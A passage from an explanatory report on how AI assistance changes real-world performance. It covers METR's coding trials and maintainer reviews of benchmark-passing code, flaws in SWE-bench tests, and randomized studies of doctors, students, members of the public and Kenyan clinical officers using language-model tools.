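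On tasks randomly assigned to allow AI, the developers could use any AI tool or none. Most used Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet models in Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI. METR paid the developers $150 an hour, so they did not earn more by rushing. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without it, and reported how long each took, including any corrections after review.

Earlier field studies often counted lines of code or pull requests. Those counts can rise without any gain in productivity, because AI may write longer code or programmers may split their work into smaller pieces. METR avoided this problem by having developers define each task before a coin toss decided whether they could use AI for it.

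On average, the tasks with AI allowed took 34% longer. Part of that difference was bad luck, because the coin tosses had assigned slightly harder tasks to AI, judging by the developers' own forecasts. The researchers adjusted for this with the equation

log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε

Here *T* is the time a task took, *A* is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 otherwise, *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI, and *ε* is the variation the equation does not explain. Among tasks with the same forecast, those with AI allowed take *e*^β times as long as those without. The estimate of *e*^β was 1.19, a slowdown of 19%. The confidence interval runs from 2% to 39% longer (METR, 2026), so the trial is better evidence that there was a slowdown than of how large it was.

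| | Change in time when developers could use AI |
|---|---|
| Forecast by 34 economists | −39% |
| Forecast by 54 machine-learning experts | −38% |
| Developers' forecast | −24% |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | −20% |
| Measured | +19% |

On average, a task that would have taken the developers 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it, and they later believed it had taken 80. Their forecasts of how long individual tasks would take correlated fairly well with the actual times (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without). They also had some idea of where AI would help, since it did not slow them down on tasks where they expected it to save at least a third of the time. Overall, though, their forecasts were too optimistic about AI.

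Some developers said that working with AI took less effort, which may be why it seemed quicker. After the trial, 69% of the developers kept using Cursor. A programmer may reasonably prefer a slower method that is less tiring. But if a company had asked these developers whether AI saved them time, they would have wrongly said that it did.

Becker and colleagues checked several ways the slowdown could be an artefact. It was about the same when they measured time from screen recordings. They found only three uses of AI in 54 recordings of tasks where it was forbidden. About 12% of the tasks had not been reviewed when the study ended, but even extreme assumptions about how much correction those tasks would need kept the estimated slowdown between 14% and 23%. The study's main weakness is its sample of just 16 developers, all experts in large, old projects with strict standards. The researchers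 say that AI might greatly speed up work on a new project or in unfamiliar code.

### Code that passed the tests but needed repairs

In August 2025, METR looked at scoring as a possible explanation. For its *Research Update*, staff gave 18 issues from two of the trial's repositories to an AI agent, a system that edits files and runs commands without a person directing each step. The agent, which used Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote code that passed all the human programmers' tests in 38% of attempts, with a margin of error of 19 percentage points.

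METR's staff then read 15 of the agent's pull requests and judged that a maintainer could not have merged any of them without changes. Four had passed the tests, but one of those had a fault in its main function. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had missing or poor documentation, and three had formatting or similar faults. These faults were about as common in the code that passed as in the code that failed, so passing the tests did little to show whether the rest of the work was complete.

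In the formula for team accuracy, *a* is 0.38 if unit tests decide what counts as right. If the standard is code that a maintainer could merge, *a* is zero among the 15 changes reviewed, though with so few changes the true share could be as high as about one in five. Both figures describe the same agent on tasks from the same set, and they differ because of who or what judged the code.

Poor documentation and untidy code can be quick to fix. METR's staff estimated that a person would need 42 minutes on average to make one of the 15 pull requests fit to merge, or 26 minutes for the four that had passed the tests. The maintainers had taken an average of 1.3 hours, or 78 minutes, to do the tasks. If a developer received the agent's code and spent time only on repairs, the times relative to the original work would be

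42 / 78 ≈ 0.54 and 26 / 78 ≈ 0.33

Repairs alone don't produce a slowdown, because the developer would still save 46% of the time on an average change and 67% on one that had passed the tests. A task that takes 19% longer than 78 minutes takes about 93 minutes, so 51 minutes remain unexplained after the average repair.

Some of that time could come from drafts that developers threw away. Suppose a developer spends *c* minutes prompting the AI, waiting for it and reading its code, then keeps the draft with probability *p* and otherwise starts again without AI. The expected time in minutes is

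c + 42p + 78(1 − p)

For the time per task to reach 93 minutes, *c* would have to be 51 minutes if the developer kept every draft, 33 if they kept half of them, and 15 if they kept none. Losing 15 minutes per task is therefore enough to explain the slowdown if the developer kept no drafts.

These figures are rough. METR's staff estimated the repair times while looking at the human programmer's finished version, and someone without it would first have to find the faults. The agent also worked alone, whereas the developers in the trial could correct the AI as it worked.

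### Where the extra time may have gone

The screen recordings support part of this explanation. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions in Cursor, although this figure can't be used as *p* because it measures single suggestions rather than whole drafts. One developer reported wasting at least an hour trying to solve an issue with AI before deleting the code and writing it by hand. Three-quarters of the developers said they read every line the AI wrote, and 56% said they often had to make major changes.

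In the recordings of tasks with AI, developers spent about 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output and 4% waiting for it. If those shares held across the trial, the two activities added about 15% to the time the same work would have taken without AI (0.13 × 1.19 ≈ 0.15). Developers also spent time writing prompts, and the screen was idle a little more often. They spent less of their time writing code and searching for information, but evidently didn't save enough time to offset these additions.

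Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown and found evidence for five. The developers were too optimistic about AI, so they may have used it where it slowed them down. They knew their repositories very well, and the slowdown was larger on the kinds of task they knew best. The repositories were large and complicated, and the AI's output was often unreliable. The AI also lacked knowledge that nobody had written down. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because older data depended on it, but found this hard to convey to the model.

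Optimism differs from the other causes in this list because the developers were free to ignore the AI. If they had cared only about speed and had known when AI would slow them down, they would have done those tasks without it and lost no time. As with the consultants, the harm depended on people using AI where it didn't help. The evidence for each cause is only suggestive, because the researchers had to divide 246 tasks into small groups to look for it.

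A developer's familiarity with the code also limits what a benchmark score can predict. An agent that resolves half the issues in a repository might save a newcomer days of reading but save no time for the person who wrote the code.

### What maintainers would merge

METR's own staff did the August review, which covered a single model. In March 2026 METR published a larger review by four maintainers from three of the projects in SWE-bench Verified. They assessed 296 pull requests, 265 of which had passed the benchmark's tests. The pull requests came from five models, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each pull request.

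Reviewers can be strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave the maintainers 47 human pull requests that the projects had originally merged. The maintainers would have merged only 68% of these pull requests. METR therefore divided each model's result by 0.68. If maintainers would merge 34% of a model's attempts, its adjusted score is 50%.

On average, the share of changes that maintainers would merge was 24 percentage points below the test score with this adjustment and 35 points below without it. Even with the adjustment, about half of the changes that passed the tests would have failed review. Some were badly written or ignored the project's conventions, and some broke other parts of the code or didn't resolve the issue.

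The adjustment assumes that maintainers reject good AI code about as often as good human code. The maintainers may have recognised some of the human changes, which their own projects had already merged. That would have raised the 68% and made the AI's adjusted scores too low. But METR told them to ignore missing tests, which made the review easier for the AI.

Two models with nearly the same test score could still differ in code quality. OpenAI's GPT-5 had 61 changes that passed the tests and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had 63, but reviewers found GPT-5 substantially weaker on code quality than Anthropic's models. METR still considers benchmarks useful for comparing models. It suspects that similar gaps affect other tests that people use to forecast useful work, including one based on GDPval, a benchmark made from real jobs.

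METR does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each had one attempt, whereas a human programmer normally gets comments and revises. Many of the rejected changes might have become acceptable after comments from a maintainer, but those comments would have taken the maintainer time that a benchmark score does not measure.

### Faults in the tests

METR's review suggests that the unit tests accept some work they should reject, and OpenAI's audits show that they also reject good work. In February 2026, OpenAI stopped using SWE-bench Verified, which it had introduced 18 months earlier. Its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives contamination as one reason, because tasks or their solutions had appeared in models' training data. A model that has seen a solution can pass by remembering it, but that doesn't help a programmer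 with a new bug.

OpenAI also examined the 27.6% of the benchmark's tasks that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them had tests that rejected correct solutions. That is at least 16% of the whole benchmark (0.276 × 0.594 ≈ 0.164). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and faulty tests caused some of the remaining failures.

This seems to conflict with a check by METR, in which maintainers looked at 31 AI-written changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues, and found only one issue where the tests had rejected acceptable work. But a test can wrongly reject correct solutions even if the changes that failed it in this sample had real faults. METR's sample was also small and came from only three projects.

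OpenAI recommended that AI model developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. On its 731 public tasks, the best pass rate rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* then estimated that about 30% of these tasks were broken too, and withdrew the recommendation. An automatic filter had flagged 286 tasks as suspicious. Five software engineers reviewed each one and judged 249 broken, while a separate review by AI agents and a researcher put the number at 200.

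Some tests required details that the instructions never mentioned, and some instructions pointed to the wrong behaviour. Other tests checked too little, so an incomplete solution could pass. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80% must have passed at least a third of the broken ones, so its score partly reflects lenient tests, lucky guesses or remembered solutions.

OpenAI had an interest in finding overly strict tests, because they sometimes unfairly lowered the scores of models it sells. But it also reported tests that were too lenient, and Epoch AI likewise labels SWE-bench Verified as flawed. OpenAI attributes the flaws to how designers make such benchmarks. Programmers wrote the original issues for colleagues who could ask questions, and wrote the tests to check one particular solution. Without that context, the issue and tests may not make sense as a standalone task.

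### The second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, including agents that could carry out longer tasks. It had 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, and more than 800 tasks. METR reported in February 2026 that the returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the new developers took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so neither result would be firm evidence of a saving even if the trial had gone as planned.

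METR considers the data unreliable because the developers had become reluctant to work without AI. Some would not take part for that reason. Between 30% and 50% of those who did said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which gave developers less reason to put up with working without AI.

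In an invented example, a developer has ten tasks that would each take an hour without AI. AI would halve the time for four of them and make no difference to the rest, saving two hours out of ten, or 20%. If the developer submits only one of those four tasks to the trial, along with the other six, the trial can detect a saving of only half an hour in seven hours, or about 7%.

Other problems made the results hard to interpret. Some developers were less likely to finish tasks when they could not use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Developers who ran several agents at once had trouble saying how long each task had taken. METR believes AI probably speeds developers up more than it did in early 2025, but considers its data very weak evidence of how much more.

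*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalysed the published data and found a time saving of 6% overall. The saving was 12% on tasks where the developers had expected AI to save at least an hour, and 5% on the others. TFD then roughly estimated the effect of the missing tasks and people, using assumptions that deliberately favoured AI, and arrived at 20%. Nobody has data on the missing tasks, so the 20% figure is only an illustration and does not correct the 6% estimate.

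The developers' own impressions are far more favourable. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including programmers, researchers and managers. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, which would mean taking 67% less time. Median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become were lower, between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the question. Speed can rise more than value because people may use AI to quickly build things they would not otherwise have thought worth building.

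Subtracting the trial's results from the survey's wouldn't show how much people now exaggerate, because the people, the tasks and sometimes the tools were different. But there are reasons to doubt the largest claims. Seven respondents gave at least two estimates of a tenfold or greater increase in value. METR could see public results from two of these respondents and was confident that both had overstated the gain. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew about the first trial.

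### From writing code to releasing software

Other researchers have followed AI-assisted code through review and release. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told staff in June 2025 to use AI to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. It covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers between January 2024 and April 2026. Monthly pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

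Some of that increase might have happened without AI, so the researchers compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, and subtracted the change among colleagues whose AI use had not changed at that time. Their main estimate was a 1.46-fold increase at the level of use reached in April 2026. Two stricter methods gave average increases after adoption of only about 14% and 18%, neither clearly distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that these methods understate a gain that grows with use. Developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it, so the exact size of the effect remains uncertain.

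In repositories created since 2022, developers submitted about 44% more pull requests after starting to use AI, while in older ones the increase was about 12% and could have been due to chance. METR's first trial took place in old, large repositories, so the two results are consistent with AI helping least there. The newer repositories also used more modern technology, and the researchers couldn't fully separate its effect from that of the repositories' age.

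Reviewers had trouble keeping up. The company's pull requests grew by a factor of 3.1, but the number of people reviewing them grew by a factor of only 1.5, so the number per reviewer about doubled. The share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. The share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%, and the share that a person approved without comment stayed at about half.

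The share of pull requests that no person reviewed rose from 11% to 32%. The total number of pull requests also roughly tripled, so the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold (0.32 × 3.1 / 0.11 ≈ 9). In the formula for team accuracy, less checking would tend to lower *w*, the chance that the final result is right when the AI is wrong.

He and colleagues did not find an increase in errors. The share of pull requests that undid earlier changes stayed flat or fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow AI-written code with a bug fix than with a new feature. This is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But programmers can only undo mistakes that someone has noticed, and these measures miss faults that make code harder to change years later.

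Projects outside the company show a less consistent decline in review. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from AI developers and larger organisations with AI projects. People other than the author formally reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no trace of AI, and the rate for those with traces of AI was typically 8.1 percentage points lower. Weighting the figures by contributor removed the gap, so a few very active contributors may account for it.

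In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed the work through to the release of finished software. Using data on more than 100,000 GitHub developers, they compared each person who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week a year earlier, because many apparent non-users may now be using AI privately. Developers who had adopted all three generations of tools, from automatic completion to independent agents, made 180% more commits (recorded sets of changes to the code) and worked on 50% more projects, but published only 30% more releases.

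The researchers explain the difference by the human work that remains at each stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. They describe each stage with a standard economic formula in which AI-assisted output from the stage before, *X*, combines with human effort, *H*. In a simplified version,

Y = [s·X^ρ + (1 − s)·H^ρ]^(1/ρ)

Here *Y* is the stage's output, *s* is the weight on *X*, and ρ depends on how easily one input can replace the other. The researchers estimated this ease, called the elasticity of substitution, at 0.25, which corresponds to ρ = −3 and means that extra code is a poor replacement for human effort. If *s* is 0.5 and both inputs start at 1, doubling *X* with AI while people do no more than before raises *Y* by only 21%. Even unlimited code would raise it by only 26%. A company that wants more finished software would then also have to find more reviewers or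 make review faster.

Developers who adopt AI may also be starting more ambitious projects at the same time, so the comparison could overstate the effect of the tools. The researchers found no difference in trend between the two groups before adoption, and they checked their method on developers who switched to coding tools without AI. The earlier paper *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2025) estimated a much smaller effect, a 3.6% rise in developers' quarterly output, with AI writing an estimated 29% of Python functions in the United States.

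A benchmark of issues and unit tests covers the code-writing stage, where Demirer and colleagues found the largest gains. Even if it predicted those gains exactly, it would overstate the increase in software that reaches users. The researchers also looked at four marketplaces for apps and other software, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps had risen since mid-2025 in most of them, but total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them, and the data do not show which.

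## Doctors and patients using chatbots for medical decisions

MedQA, a well-established medical benchmark, consists of multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams. About 60% is a passing score, and language models now get nearly perfect marks on such exams. But in an exam question, somebody has already examined the patient and chosen the facts worth mentioning. Researchers have therefore run trials in which doctors or members of the public use a model to make medical decisions. Some teams also tested the model alone on the same cases, which makes it possible to compare the model's score with that of people using it.

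### Doctors diagnosing with GPT-4

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested 50 doctors in the United States, about half of them still in specialist training. Half the doctors, chosen at random, could use GPT-4 as well as their usual resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, while the rest had only the usual resources. Each doctor had an hour to work through up to six short written cases, which were based on real patients and included the history, physical examination and laboratory results. The cases had never been published, so they could not have been in GPT-4's training data.

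Goh and colleagues scored doctors' reasoning as well as their final diagnoses, whereas many studies of diagnosis score only the final answer. For each case, the doctors listed three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each one, the diagnosis they thought most likely, and up to three next steps, such as further tests. Each plausible diagnosis earned 1 point, plus up to 2 points for the findings that supported it and up to 2 for the findings against it. The final diagnosis earned up to 2 points. Two experienced doctors graded each case without knowing whether the participant had used GPT-4.

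Doctors' median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The estimated difference was 2 percentage points, with a confidence interval from −4 to 8, so the trial rules out a large benefit but not a modest one. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, about 16 points higher than doctors using it. That 16-point gap is much less certain than it looks, because the researchers ran GPT-4 only three times on each of the six cases. Their confidence interval for GPT-4's lead over doctors without AI ran from 2 to 30 points.

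Part of GPT-4's lead may come from how the cases were scored. With three diagnoses per case, the findings for and against them are worth up to 12 points, compared with 2 for the final diagnosis. A language model can list these findings in seconds, while a doctor who is sure of the diagnosis may see little reason to write them all down. When the researchers looked only at the final diagnosis, doctors with GPT-4 had 1.9 times the odds of being at least partly right, but the interval (0.9 to 4.0) again includes 1, which would mean no effect.

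Goh and colleagues suggest that prompting may explain why the doctors did not match GPT-4. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several attempts and gave GPT-4 the whole case, whereas the doctors had no training in prompting and could type whatever they liked. Doctors who already used chatbots more than once a month gained 5 points and the others lost half a point, but both estimates are too uncertain to show that experience helped. The 2026 review *Augmentation or erosion* adds that the doctors may have held on to their first impression or dismissed correct suggestions that contradicted it. As the review points out, the trial tested none of these explanations. All 22 doctors whose chat records survived had used GPT-4, so a failure to use it does not explain the result.

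The researchers warn against concluding that GPT-4 should diagnose patients unsupervised. GPT-4 worked from summaries written by doctors who had already interviewed and examined the patients. Its score of 92% on those summaries is weak evidence of how well it would have collected the information itself.

### Where access helped more

A companion trial, *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning*, tested treatment decisions instead of diagnosis. Ninety-two doctors answered open-ended questions about five vignettes, and graders scored the answers using rubrics that an expert panel had agreed on. The doctors with GPT-4 scored 6.5 percentage points higher (confidence interval 2.7 to 10.2) and took about two minutes longer per case, according to *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, a review of such studies.

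The two trials' results are compatible, because the treatment trial's 6.5-point difference lies within the diagnostic trial's interval of −4 to 8. GPT-4 could have helped about equally in both, with the diagnostic trial too small to detect it. In the treatment trial, doctors using GPT-4 also spent two minutes longer on each case, and the extra time alone may have improved their scores.

Medical students have gained far more from chatbots than qualified doctors have. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, 68 students diagnosed diseases of the joints and immune system. Those with a language model put the correct diagnosis first 77.5% of the time, compared with 32.4% for those without. On a case of granulomatosis with polyangiitis, a rare inflammation of the blood vessels, 85.3% of the students with a model were right, compared with none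 of those without. The largest gains went to people who could hardly do the task alone, as with the consultants who used AI to write code.

### Errors planted in the advice

In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) tested how 44 doctors in Pakistan responded to wrong advice from a chatbot. (Automation bias means overreliance on automated advice.) All the doctors had completed 20 hours of training on language models, including how to evaluate the models' output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six vignettes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. One group was offered unaltered recommendations, which were free of errors. For the other group, the researchers had inserted serious errors into three of the six recommendations.

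The score for overall diagnostic reasoning averaged 84.9% with sound advice and 73.3% when half the advice was wrong. The score for the top diagnosis fell from 90.5% to 76.1%, a drop of 14.4 percentage points. After statistical adjustment, the researchers estimated this drop at 18.3 points.

These figures allow a rough estimate of *w*, the chance that the person is right when the AI is wrong. In the group with sound advice, *a* is 1, so the team's accuracy is simply *r*, or 0.905. In the other group, *a* is 0.5. If those doctors did as well on their three sound vignettes as the first group did, then

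0.761 = 0.5 × 0.905 + 0.5 × w

and *w* is about 0.62. With the adjusted drop, *w* is about 0.54. So these doctors still reached the right diagnosis in somewhat more than half of the cases where the advice was wrong, compared with nine in ten where it was right.

The estimate has two weaknesses. The researchers' summary gives no separate scores for the flawed vignettes, which may have been harder or easier than the rest. Also, a reasonable alternative to the best diagnosis earned half the points, according to the trial's registry entry (reproduced by MedPath), so the top-diagnosis score is not simply the share of correct answers.

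About 70% of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician, a digest of medical research. The raw drop on the flawed vignettes was about 29 points (twice 14.4). If the errors harmed only the doctors who saw them, the drop among those doctors was about 41 points (29 / 0.7 ≈ 41). A benchmark can't measure the overall drop, because it depends on how often doctors open the tool as well as on how they judge what they read.

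An AI system that is wrong half the time would be a poor choice for a hospital. With the same *r* and *w* but an AI that errs on one case in 20, the formula gives

T = 0.95 × 0.905 + 0.05 × 0.62 ≈ 0.89

which is less than two points below the result with perfect advice. But real errors may be harder to catch than planted ones. An AI system working normally tends to fail on difficult or unusual cases, where the doctor is also more likely to be wrong, and *w* would then be lower than in the experiment. The trial also had no group without AI, so it can't show how much error doctors could tolerate before they would do better without the tool. Nor can it show whether the 20 hours of training helped, since every participant had taken the course.

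A later trial tested whether changing what doctors see could reduce the harm. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, 72 doctors trained in AI diagnosed six vignettes with advice from ChatGPT-5.1, a newer model, and the researchers again planted errors in three. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on benchmarks and, for each case, a red, yellow or green light showing how three language models from different families rated the advice. These doctors scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others (confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

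The trial added the benchmark figure and the lights together, so its results can't show which of them helped. The lights seem more likely to have helped, since an average benchmark score doesn't identify which three recommendations are wrong. The method may also work less well in a clinic than it did in the trial. Other models have a good chance of spotting an error that researchers insert into a model's answer, but they may miss one that a model made because the case was hard, since the same case may mislead them too.

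Experts seem to resist wrong advice better than other people do, although the evidence is mixed. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes an experiment in which nearly 800 people, from members of the public to primary care doctors, used an AI tool to diagnose skin conditions. When a language model explained the AI's diagnosis, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13% if the AI was right and fell by about 21% if it was wrong. If both figures are percentage points, laypeople benefit only when

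13a > 21(1 − a)

that is, when the AI is right more than about 62% of the time. MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, which appears to describe the same experiment, reports that wrong advice did not mislead the clinicians, and that they did best when they saw only the AI's prediction with no explanation. On the other hand, *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, cites a simulation with 223 health professionals in which wrong advice pushed accuracy below what they achieved unaided. Skin conditions that a doctor recognises on sight may leave less room for doubt than a complicated written case.

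### Members of the public with a chatbot

Patients increasingly consult chatbots before they see a doctor. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) describes a University of Oxford experiment with 1,298 adults in the United Kingdom. Participants read everyday medical scenarios and imagined themselves as the patient. They chose one of five courses of action, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the medical conditions behind their choice. Three doctors wrote the ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each. Four other doctors listed the relevant conditions without knowing the intended answers.

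The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. Three groups used a chatbot, either GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it replies. The control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly search engines or trusted sites such as the National Health Service website. The researchers also gave the scenarios directly to the models.

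| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone: named a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Alone: chose the right course of action | 64.7% | 48.8% | 55.5% |
| With a participant: mentioned a relevant condition in the chat | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |

Participants using chatbots did much worse than the models alone. In every chatbot group, fewer than 34.5% of final answers named a relevant condition, and fewer than 44.2% gave the right course of action. The control group chose the right course about as often, but had 1.76 times the odds of naming a relevant condition, which it did in a little under half of its answers. For naming conditions, the gain over the person and the gain over the better partner were therefore both negative.

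The scoring of conditions probably exaggerates the models' lead. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it was on the doctors' list, with no penalty for wrong ones, so longer answers had more chances to score. Participants listed only 1.33 conditions on average. The gap was smaller on the question about what to do, which had a single right answer. The models alone averaged 56.3% on it, compared with about 43% for participants overall.

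### Where the conversations lost information

The models named a relevant condition in about 95% of attempts when given the full scenario, but in only about 69% of conversations with participants. Even if everyone who named a relevant condition had learned it from the chatbot, only about half of the participants who saw one in their conversation included it in their answers (34.5 / 68.6 ≈ 0.50).

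To understand the first loss, the researchers read 30 conversations. In 16 of them, the participant's opening message left out information the model needed, and the participant added symptoms later in only 7 of those 16. Some participants asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited what the model could usefully reply. People in *ChatBench* also left out details. Patients often don't know which symptoms matter, so doctors normally ask questions to get the missing information.

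The models also made mistakes that had little to do with missing facts. One gave the Australian emergency number to a person in Britain. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

The second loss came from participants' difficulty in choosing among the chatbot's suggestions. The chatbot suggested an average of 2.21 possible conditions per conversation, and 34.0% of those were correct. Of the conditions participants put in their final answers, 38.7% were correct, which is only slightly better than if they had picked from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed pretty confident.

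Several limits affect how far the study applies to real patients. The participants weren't ill, and someone with real chest pain might describe it more fully, or might panic. The scenarios covered common conditions, for which a search engine works well. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may ask better questions. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but think it is unclear whether people using those models would also do better.

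### Exam questions and simulated patients as predictors

The Oxford team also checked whether two standard kinds of test would have predicted these results. For the first, they selected 236 MedQA questions that mentioned the conditions in their scenarios. They compared each model's score on those questions with the accuracy of participants who used the same model on the matching scenario, which gave 30 comparisons across three models and ten scenarios. The MedQA score was higher than participants' accuracy at naming conditions in all 30 comparisons, and at choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases, a model scored above 80% while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right. The MedQA scores were largely uncorrelated with participants' accuracy.

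Some of that lack of correlation may be noise. Only 6 of the exam questions concerned tinnitus and 10 concerned subarachnoid haemorrhage, so one lucky guess could move a score on either topic by 10 points or more. With only three models, the study also couldn't test whether MedQA ranks models correctly by their usefulness to patients. It does show that people using a model could fail to understand a case even when the model had a high exam score on that topic.

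The other test replaced the participants with patients simulated by GPT-4o, which was instructed to use everyday language, to have no medical knowledge and not to invent symptoms. Each simulated patient consulted one of the three chatbots and then answered the same two questions. This was repeated ten times for each pairing of scenario and chatbot. The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, both well above the rates for real participants.

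The simulated patients mostly did not struggle with the same scenarios as real people, so researchers could not correct for the simulation's optimism by subtracting a fixed amount. When simulated patients scored 10 points higher on one scenario than on another for choosing the course of action, real participants scored only 2 to 3 points higher. For naming conditions, there was no relationship between the two groups' scores. The simulated patients were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of scenario and model, they chose the right course of action either every time or never, whereas real people given the same scenario and chatbot differed widely.

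Simulated patients are closer to practice than exam questions, because the information has to pass through a conversation. But GPT-4o was probably better than most people at picking out the important facts in each scenario. A more realistic simulation would have to leave out the details that people leave out, and researchers can identify those details only by studying real users.

### A tool that checks the clinical record in Kenya

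Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma in medicine, see most of the patients at Penda Health, a company that runs primary care clinics in Nairobi. Penda's AI tool, AI Consult, runs inside the electronic record. As the officer fills in the record, an OpenAI model reads the entries and gives a green signal if it finds no problem, yellow for minor issues and red for serious concerns. The officer can read the advice, copy parts of it into the record or ignore it.

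Penda took several attempts to develop the tool. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), a study in which OpenAI took part, reports that Penda first used software with fixed decision trees, which could not handle the variety of problems its staff see. Penda then tried an early assistant based on a language model, which improved care in some ways. But Penda concluded that the tool had to appear when staff make decisions, with few enough alerts that they would keep reading them. Penda also planned to work closely with its clinicians so that more of them would use it.

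The study covered about 40,000 patient visits. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports that clinicians in the study kept more complete records and followed clinical standards more closely, which led to fewer errors in diagnosis and treatment. OpenAI had a commercial interest in a good result, and Penda was evaluating its own tool. The study measured what clinicians did, rather than whether patients recovered.

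To test whether AI Consult made a difference to patients, Agweyu and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without it. They followed 9,691 patients for two weeks in 2025. The main outcome was treatment failure, which included coming back with the same symptoms, needing emergency care, or being harmed by a missed diagnosis or wrong prescription. Doctors judged each case without knowing whether the patient's officer had used the AI.

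Treatment failed for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the other group. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower with AI, but the confidence interval ran from 45% lower to 8% higher. The adjustment reversed the direction of the result, probably because the groups were unevenly spread across the clinics. One clinic contributed 1,088 patients to the AI group and 401 to the other. The researchers conclude that any benefit is probably modest. They had designed the trial to detect a halving of treatment failures, so it could easily have missed a smaller effect.

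The officers' records did improve. A panel of family doctors reviewed 2,000 visits, and the odds that it rated the diagnosis and treatment plan as appropriate were about 1.7 times as high with AI. This may partly reflect how the records were written, since officers could copy the AI's suggestions into them. At BCG, AI also made reports read better whether or not the conclusion was right. There was no clear change in how officers prescribed antibiotics and malaria drugs for the conditions the researchers tracked, or in how they treated high blood pressure. Better records may still help the next clinician, but a two-week trial would not show this.

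The panel also reviewed 1,000 pieces of advice that had come with a red alert. It rated 91.8% of them as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and 4.2% as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. The officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered their decision unjustified in 716 cases. Since it had rated only 82 pieces of advice as neutral or worse, at least 634 of those decisions concerned sound advice. Most of these were presumably cases of under-reliance, in which the officer failed to act on a good warning. The doctors in Qazi's trial, by contrast, mostly lost accuracy through overreliance. A doctor can easily adopt an answer that arrives before they have decided, but an officer who gets a warning afterwards has to change a decision, perhaps with other patients waiting.

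AI Consult differs from the chatbots in the other trials in several ways that could explain its better results. It reads what the officer has recorded, so nobody has to decide what to type into a chat, although it misses any symptom the officer didn't record. Its instructions refer to Kenyan treatment guidelines. The officers form their own view first. They also have less training than the doctors in the American trials, which leaves more room for improvement. No trial has varied these features one at a time, so their separate contributions are unknown.

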